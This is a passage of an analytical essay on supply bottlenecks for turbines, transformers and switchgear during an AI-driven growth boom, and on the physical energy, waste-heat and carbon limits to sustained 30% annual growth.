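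These contracts overstate the shortage somewhat. At the end of 2025, 43 of the 83 gigawatts under contract at GE Vernova (2026) were slot reservations, for which customers had often paid deposits of 20% to 25% to hold a place on the production line. Many of these customers had not yet hired a builder or secured fuel, so some of their projects will probably never go ahead, like the speculative ones in the interconnection queues.

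Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, then lower it for users. The IEA reported in February 2025 that large transformers took up to four years to obtain, nearly twice as long as in 2021, and cost about 75% more than in 2019. A decade earlier, the US Department of Energy had put the usual wait at five to 16 months. Wood Mackenzie expected American supply of power transformers to fall 30% short of demand in 2025.

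High-voltage switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that cut off the current when something goes wrong, is also slow to arrive. Wood Mackenzie estimated in late 2023 that American buyers were waiting almost three years for high-voltage circuit breakers. GE Vernova's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) shows that the company's backlog of grid equipment, which includes switchgear and transformers, more than quadrupled in three years to about $26 billion.

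### What limits output?

The hardest parts of a gas turbine to make are the blades nearest the flame. They work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so they need fine cooling channels inside. Foundries cast the blades from nickel alloys around ceramic cores, then dissolve the cores to leave the channels. They often grow each blade as a single crystal. Small flaws can ruin a blade. Only a few foundries can do this work at scale, and they also supply jet engine makers.

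A large transformer needs a core of grain-oriented electrical steel, which wastes little energy when its magnetic field reverses. Steelmakers produce it by rolling silicon steel very thin and heating it for days so that its crystals line up. The United States has only one producer of this steel. Skilled workers wind copper and paper insulation around the core's legs, largely by hand, and the factory dries the assembly in a vacuum and fills it with oil. Most large transformers are custom designs. Each must pass high-voltage tests before it leaves the factory, and one that fails may have to be taken apart, which blocks the test hall for other transformers.

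Switchgear makers need sealed chambers that can interrupt a large current, and specialised laboratories must test each new design. Switchgear and transformers both need bushings, insulated sleeves that carry a live conductor through a metal wall. GE Vernova agreed in October 2026 to buy Trench, a maker of bushings and other high-voltage parts, for $9 billion. In Europe, makers must also redesign much of their switchgear because EU law is phasing out the greenhouse gas that insulates most of it.

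Labour limits output in all three industries, though it is not always the main limit. In late 2025, GE Vernova gave its turbine workers substantial raises in return for working normal shifts on Saturdays and Sundays, which allowed more output from the same machines. But its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said extra shifts would probably not add much more. The company was also installing about 400 new machines, most of them by the end of 2026, but it did not expect the full increase in output until 2028 because its suppliers needed time to catch up.

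### Why makers hesitate to expand

The gas turbine industry has been through two slumps since 2002. American developers opened about 57 gigawatts of gas plants that year, a record, and then orders collapsed. Demand fell again in the 2010s. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world would buy about 110 large gas turbines a year, while the industry could make around 400. Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts, and GE announced 12,000 in its power business. A year later GE wrote off about $22 billion, mostly from past acquisitions in that business.

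After losses like these, manufacturers want evidence that demand will last. In October 2025, GE Vernova saw no justification yet for making more than 20 gigawatts of turbines a year, Utility Dive reported. By December, it was planning to make 24 gigawatts a year by 2028. Half of the increase would come, without new investment, from a French factory that makes an older, less efficient turbine.

Strazik was more cautious about grid equipment, because more companies can make it and future supply is harder to predict. An analyst at the December event noted that Chinese, Korean and Brazilian firms were adding transformer capacity in the United States. In 2024, Cleveland-Cliffs, the only American producer of grain-oriented steel, announced a transformer factory in West Virginia, but it dropped the plan in 2025.

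Still, most of the large makers are expanding. *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026) covers some of the main announcements. *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (StatementDog, 2025) covers the plans of Prolec, a transformer maker that GE Vernova agreed to buy outright in 2025.

| Date reported | Company | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hitachi Energy | $457 million transformer factory in Virginia, due to open in 2028 |
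| October 2025 | Prolec | About $300 million for transformer plants in the United States and Mexico |
| December 2025 | GE Vernova | Gas turbine output to rise from 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 24 in 2028 |
| August 2026 | Siemens Energy | 50% more transformer capacity by 2030 |
| August 2026 | Mitsubishi | Twice as much manufacturing capacity for gas turbines |

GE Vernova met its first target on time, reaching 5 gigawatts in a quarter, a rate of 20 gigawatts a year. High prices are also attracting competitors. Ansaldo Energia, an Italian manufacturer, has returned to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But the GE Vernova and Siemens Energy plans in the table each amount to growth of only about 10% a year.

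Manufacturers do not lack the money to expand production. In October 2026, GE Vernova doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion. In December 2025, it had planned to invest $10 billion in equipment and research over four years. High prices also make it profitable to limit expansion, as long as competitors do the same.

Restraint may turn out to be a mistake, because GE Vernova's forecasts have been too low. In December 2025 the company expected its total backlog, including services, to reach $200 billion by 2028. Four months later, GE Vernova's *1Q 2026 Financial Results & Outlook* (2026) moved the date to 2027, and by October the company had moved it to the end of 2026. Higher prices account for part of the faster growth. Siemens Energy's executives now think strong turbine demand could last through 2035, according to Penrod's *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through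 2035* (2026).

### Production time and waiting time

A transformer that arrives after four years has spent most of that time as an order on a list. Binder's model allows three months for making one, and leaves out the backlog. The wait for a new order depends on how much work is ahead of it:

waiting time = backlog / yearly output

For GE Vernova's turbines this gives 122/20, or about six years. The wait would be shorter if output grew while the buyer waited. With output growing at a continuous rate g, it is

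ln(1 + g × backlog / yearly output) / g

| Annual growth in turbine output | Wait for a new order, years |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 30% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 |

Leaving out the backlog of orders makes sense only once fast growth is steady and buyers order well ahead. Unlike a half-finished transformer, an order that hasn't been started ties up no steel, copper or factory space.

At the start of a boom, turbine factories would have far too little capacity. If world electricity supply doubled in four years, in line with Binder's estimate, and gas kept its share of about a fifth, the new gas plants would need about 200 gigawatts of turbines a year, even if they ran 90% of the time. That is three times what the industry can make now.

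Binder's simulation of the first doublings treats a turbine-blade foundry as average metalworking. If foundries take longer to expand than the average, the first doubling of a gas-heavy energy supply would take longer than four years. Solar farms need no turbines, which is another reason to switch to them early, though they do need transformers if their power travels far.

### How long did wartime shortages last?

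The United States faced similar shortages when it rearmed in 1940. The worst early shortage was of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that shape metal parts for other industries. Toolmakers had reason to be wary of expanding because the government had sold its surplus tools in competition with new ones after the First World War, and their sales had collapsed in the Depression.

The government removed much of the risk by ordering tools before it knew which factories would need them and paying part of the price in advance. Output rose from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942, or almost 90% a year. The shortage was largely over by early 1943, after about two and a half years. The slump toolmakers had feared did come, and in 1944 they sold less than half as much as in 1942.

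Materials took somewhat longer. American aluminium output rose from about 148,000 tonnes in 1939 to more than 800,000 in 1943, and by the end of that year the government had begun to close smelting lines it no longer needed. Officials struggled until 1943 to stop the armed services from claiming more steel and copper than existed, and succeeded by allotting each agency a fixed amount.

Builders also worked around the shortages. Liberty ships, the standard wartime cargo vessels, used old-fashioned piston steam engines because the navy had claimed most of the turbines and gears. GE Vernova's older French turbine and the used turbines that data-centre developers are now buying are similar workarounds.

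We know from the wartime record that an industry can grow far faster than 30% a year when someone guarantees its sales. But the whole economy grew by only 17% to 19% a year between 1941 and 1943, even though nearly 15% of workers had been unemployed in 1940. New factories were also slow to reach full speed. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 but did not reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944.

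Two to three years is therefore a reasonable first guess for how long equipment shortages would last in an automation boom with guaranteed buyers. The shortages might end sooner because robots would avoid the delays Willow Run faced in training and housing its workers. But they might last longer because few firms know how to cast single-crystal turbine blades, whereas car makers and many other firms could learn to make machine tools.

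### Which shortages would robots end?

Cheap robot labour would most directly end the shortage of workers who machine parts, wind transformers, assemble switchgear and run tests at night. Robots could also build test halls and drying ovens quickly, since these are mostly ordinary construction.

Blades and electrical steel would take longer. Robots could build more foundries and furnaces, but each new casting line needs trial runs before most of its blades are good enough. Electrical steel would still need days of heating. These steps would probably add months, compared with the years that buyers wait today. AI might shorten the trials by predicting which castings will fail.

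None of this would help if owners did not want bigger factories. Suppose a $500 million factory takes two years to build and then earns $100 million a year while orders last. The investment breaks even only if demand lasts seven years from the start of construction. If robots could build the factory in six months, and scarcity doubled its yearly profit, demand would have to last only three years. Automation would therefore let investors build with less confidence in future demand, but they would still need some.

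Buyers could give manufacturers the rest of that confidence by placing firm orders. In December 2025, Strazik said GE Vernova was asking large data-centre companies to commit to minimum purchases for 2031 to 2035. It had not yet signed any such agreement, but he expected it to sign at least two in 2026. For transformers, an advisory council to the US president proposed in 2024 that the government act as buyer of last resort, as it had done for machine tools during the war. Such guarantees cost little if the boom continues, but whoever gives them has to be confident that it will continue before knowing what the robots can do.

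## How long could energy use keep growing this fast?

Starting from 20 terawatts, energy use could grow by 30% a year for about 16 years before reaching 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and for about 33 years before reaching all of it. This ceiling limits how long fast growth can last but does not prevent it from starting. Waste heat would do serious damage before the 33 years were up, and if fossil fuels powered the expansion, carbon dioxide would do so within about a decade.

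### The time to a ceiling

If energy use is now E and cannot rise above C, it can multiply by C/E at most. At a continuous growth rate g, it reaches the ceiling after

t = ln(C/E) / g years

About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. Clouds, ice and land reflect around 30% of it, and the planet absorbs the remaining 121,500 terawatts or so. That is 6,075 times the roughly 20 terawatts people use now, so energy use growing 30% a year would equal all absorbed sunlight in ln 6,075 / 0.262, or 33 years. It would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, about 61 times current use, in 16 years.

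Because growth is exponential, the exact height of the ceiling matters little, and halving it would bring it only one doubling time, or 2.6 years, closer. The growth rate matters far more. At 2025's rate of 1.7%, energy use would take about 240 years to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight and 520 years to reach all of it. There would also be little warning at the faster rate, since 13 years before reaching a ceiling the economy would still be using only 3% of the available energy.

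Land could limit solar power much sooner. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, use an estimate that competition for land would limit renewable energy to between 200,000 and 1 million terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 23 to 114 terawatts. Energy use growing 30% a year would pass the upper figure in about seven years. But this estimate depends on how much land people are willing to give up. With Binder's thin-film design, 114 terawatts would take about 4.3 million square kilometres, less than half the Sahara. Supplying electricity equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would take about 46 million square kilometres, nearly a third of the world's land.

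### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. Extra heat therefore raises the temperature until the planet loses as much energy as it gains. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, which leads to a formula from Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*:

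warming = T × [(1 + P/S)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T is the present average surface temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), P is the heat people release, and S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

| Energy use, terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Years at 30% growth | Eventual warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.016% | 0 | 0.01°C |
| 200 | 0.16% | 9 | 0.1°C |
| 1,215 | 1% | 16 | 0.7°C |
| 12,150 | 10% | 24 | 7°C |
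| 121,500 | 100% | 33 | 54°C |

Other simple models give similar results. Hein and Rudelle's model gives 0.8°C of warming at 1,215 terawatts, and *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) gives 7°C at about 12,000 terawatts.

Balbi and Lingam consider their figures underestimates because the formula leaves out atmospheric changes caused by the warming itself. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists expect such feedbacks to more than double the direct warming from carbon dioxide. If the feedbacks amplified warming from waste heat as much, energy use equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2°C.

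Waste heat is negligible today, at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. At 30% annual growth, it would match the greenhouse gas figure in about 16 years. The oceans take decades to warm fully, so temperatures would lag behind those in the table. Waste heat also stops as soon as people stop using the energy, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

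How much heat is too much depends on what people want to protect. Balbi and Lingam consider warming of 6°C, which some ecological models suggest could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and 42°C, at which the planet might start losing its water to space. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would be high enough to cause the first after 24 years and the second after 32. Hein and Rudelle assume that economic growth would stop at 7°C of total warming, of which greenhouse gases cause 2°C to 5°C. Energy use could then rise to between 3,000 and 7,600 terawatts, which it would reach after 19 to 23 years of 30% growth. Shulman suggested to 80,000 Hours that the Earth could sustain energy use of about 5% to 10% of incoming sunlight. If that energy came from fuels or fusion, it would warm the planet by roughly 5°C to 10°C, even without feedbacks.

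In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) calculates that if superintelligent AI raised economic growth to 35% a year, waste heat would boil the oceans in about 26 years. Naudé sets energy growth at 0.315 per year but divides by 0.35, and correcting this gives 30 years. The oceans hold so much water that heating them to boiling point would then take about another 75 years at that level of energy use, even if none of the extra heat escaped.

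### Why solar power adds less heat

Fuels and fusion reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms and molecules. Sunlight becomes heat anyway when it hits the ground, so a solar panel mostly changes where and when that happens. A panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly efficient panels that reflected nothing would add heat equal to 30% of the energy they collected.

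Real panels do worse because they convert only part of the sunlight they absorb. Suppose a panel turns 25% of sunlight into electricity and reflects 5%, on ground that used to reflect 30%. The site now absorbs an extra 25% of the sunlight, so each watt of electricity adds one watt of heat. A power station that converts a third of its fuel into electricity adds three watts of heat for each watt it supplies. Switching to solar power would cut the added heat by two-thirds in this example, and by more over dark ground or water. But if energy use grows 30% a year, that reduction delays any given level of warming by only about four years.

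By the same formula, panels that reflected no sunlight would still warm the Earth by about 27°C if they covered all of it.

### Carbon dioxide as an earlier limit

Carbon dioxide would cause serious warming long before waste heat did. If emissions start at E tonnes a year and grow at a continuous rate g, they add up to B tonnes after

t = ln(1 + gB/E) / g years

The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds 0.45°C, so another 1,330 billion tonnes would bring the total to 2°C. That would take 35 years at the present rate of about 38 billion tonnes a year, but nine years if emissions grew by 30% a year. After 16 years of such growth, energy use would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, and the added carbon dioxide would have caused almost 4°C of further warming, more than five times the 0.7°C from waste heat.

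Naudé cites an estimate that burning all fossil fuels would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon and warm the planet by 4°C to 10°C. At 30% growth, emissions would reach that total in less than 19 years, although oil and gas would run short earlier.

These calculations assume that emissions rise in step with energy use. Removing carbon dioxide from the air could help, but Hein and Rudelle note that cooling the planet by even a fraction of a degree would take at least a century of removal on a massive scale. An automated economy might do it faster, but would have to use energy that could otherwise have gone to growth.

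Governments or the damage from this warming would have to stop an economy from burning coal, because no physical law would. This limit applies only to fossil fuels, so an economy could avoid it by switching to solar and nuclear power within its first few doublings, though it would then grow more slowly.

### How many doublings fit beneath each ceiling?

If energy use grows in step with output, the economy can double as many times as its energy supply can. However, Hein and Rudelle found that between 1960 and 2015, world output grew roughly in proportion to energy use raised to the power 1.48, so each doubling of energy use came with a 2.8-fold rise in output. The last two columns assume that this relation continues.

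| Ceiling | Doublings of the economy, energy in step with output | Years at 30% growth | Doublings, past relation | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables, upper land estimate | 2.5 | 7 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 2°C of total warming, fossil fuels only | 3.4 | 9 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 5.9 | 16 | 8.8 | 23 |
| 6°C of warming from waste heat | 9.0 | 24 | 13.4 | 35 |
| All absorbed sunlight | 12.6 | 33 | 18.6 | 49 |

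Erdil and Besiroglu think energy use could grow a thousandfold, which is ten doublings and would take 26 years at this rate. An economy that relied on solar electricity could go through about one and a half more doublings before reaching the sunlight and land ceilings, because electricity does roughly three times as much work as the same amount of fuel energy. The past relation is less reliable because it covers a period in which energy use rose only a few times over, and the table extends it to a 6,000-fold rise.

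Even the lower ceilings would allow a much richer world. Energy use equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would provide about 150 kilowatts for each person alive today, more than 60 times the present average.

### Nachtrieb and Smith's limits

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the same mathematics to limits on Earth and beyond it. They write the time to each limit as

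t = k/r

where r is the continuous growth rate and k is the logarithm of the available multiple. Their two main cases are growth of 3% a year, close to the recent rate for electricity, and 15%, the recent rate for AI's electricity use. The last column of the table applies their method to explosive growth.

| Limit | k | Years at r = 0.03 | Years at r = 0.15 | Years at r = 0.262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
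| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 303 | 61 | 35 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 10 | 333 | 67 | 38 |
| Fusion fuel (deuterium) in the oceans runs out | 20–23 | 680 | 147 | 86 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 1,020 | 204 | 117 |
| Expansion to other stars reaches the speed of light | 34–40 | 1,343 | 237 | 129 |

If energy use grows five times as fast, it reaches a fixed limit in a fifth of the time. The time to reach the second limit, which Nachtrieb and Smith call the Kelvin limit, therefore falls from 333 years to 67.

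The 67-year figure is misleading in two ways. First, it is far too late to be a useful limit, because Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached boiling point, as the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out. At a growth rate of 0.15, waste heat could warm the Earth by 6°C after about 42 years. Second, the calculation applies AI's growth rate to all the energy the world uses, but AI accounted for only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's own consumption of about 0.05 terawatts would add roughly 40 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also simulated AI and other demand growing at separate rates, and in their simulation solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100.

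A smaller problem is that their k of 10 implies a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin, the average surface temperature Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Using the actual average of 288 kelvin shortens the 67 years to 62.

The paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain if people agreed. That is a reason for caution about the recommendation, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

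### Could growth move off Earth?

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth. That would allow energy use to double another 31 times, which would take about 82 years at 30% growth a year. He expected computing to move into space first, because chips in orbit could do research and send back only the results, such as drug designs.

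This reply assumes that people or machines use the energy in space rather than send it to Earth. Hein and Rudelle point out that power beamed down from satellites would end up as heat on Earth, just as fusion power would.

It also assumes that industry in space could build itself from materials found there. At about 270,000 Starship launches per terawatt, putting 1,215 terawatts of equipment into orbit from Earth would take more than 300 million launches. Factories on the Moon or asteroids could avoid most of those launches.

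Space industry would also have to already be large when growth on Earth stopped. If it made up 1% of the economy at that point and grew by 50% a year, total growth would drop to 0.5% and take about 12 years to return to 30%.

Expanding to other stars would extend this growth only briefly. In Nachtrieb and Smith's model, an economy growing by 30% a year would use the Sun's whole output after 117 years. Twelve years after that, it would have to spread faster than light to keep growing at the same rate.

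### Could growth stop needing more energy?

Hein and Rudelle accept that their cap on the economy would not hold if output could grow largely independently of energy use. That would depend on people continuing to find valuable new goods that take almost no energy to make.

More efficient machines could also prolong growth. Once energy use stopped rising, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would allow another 26 years of growth at 30% a year. For computing, Naudé points to a physical minimum, the Landauer limit, of about 3 × 10^-21 joules for each bit of information that a conventional chip erases at room temperature. Today's chips use far more than this, so their efficiency can still improve a lot, but at 30% a year they would eventually reach the limit.
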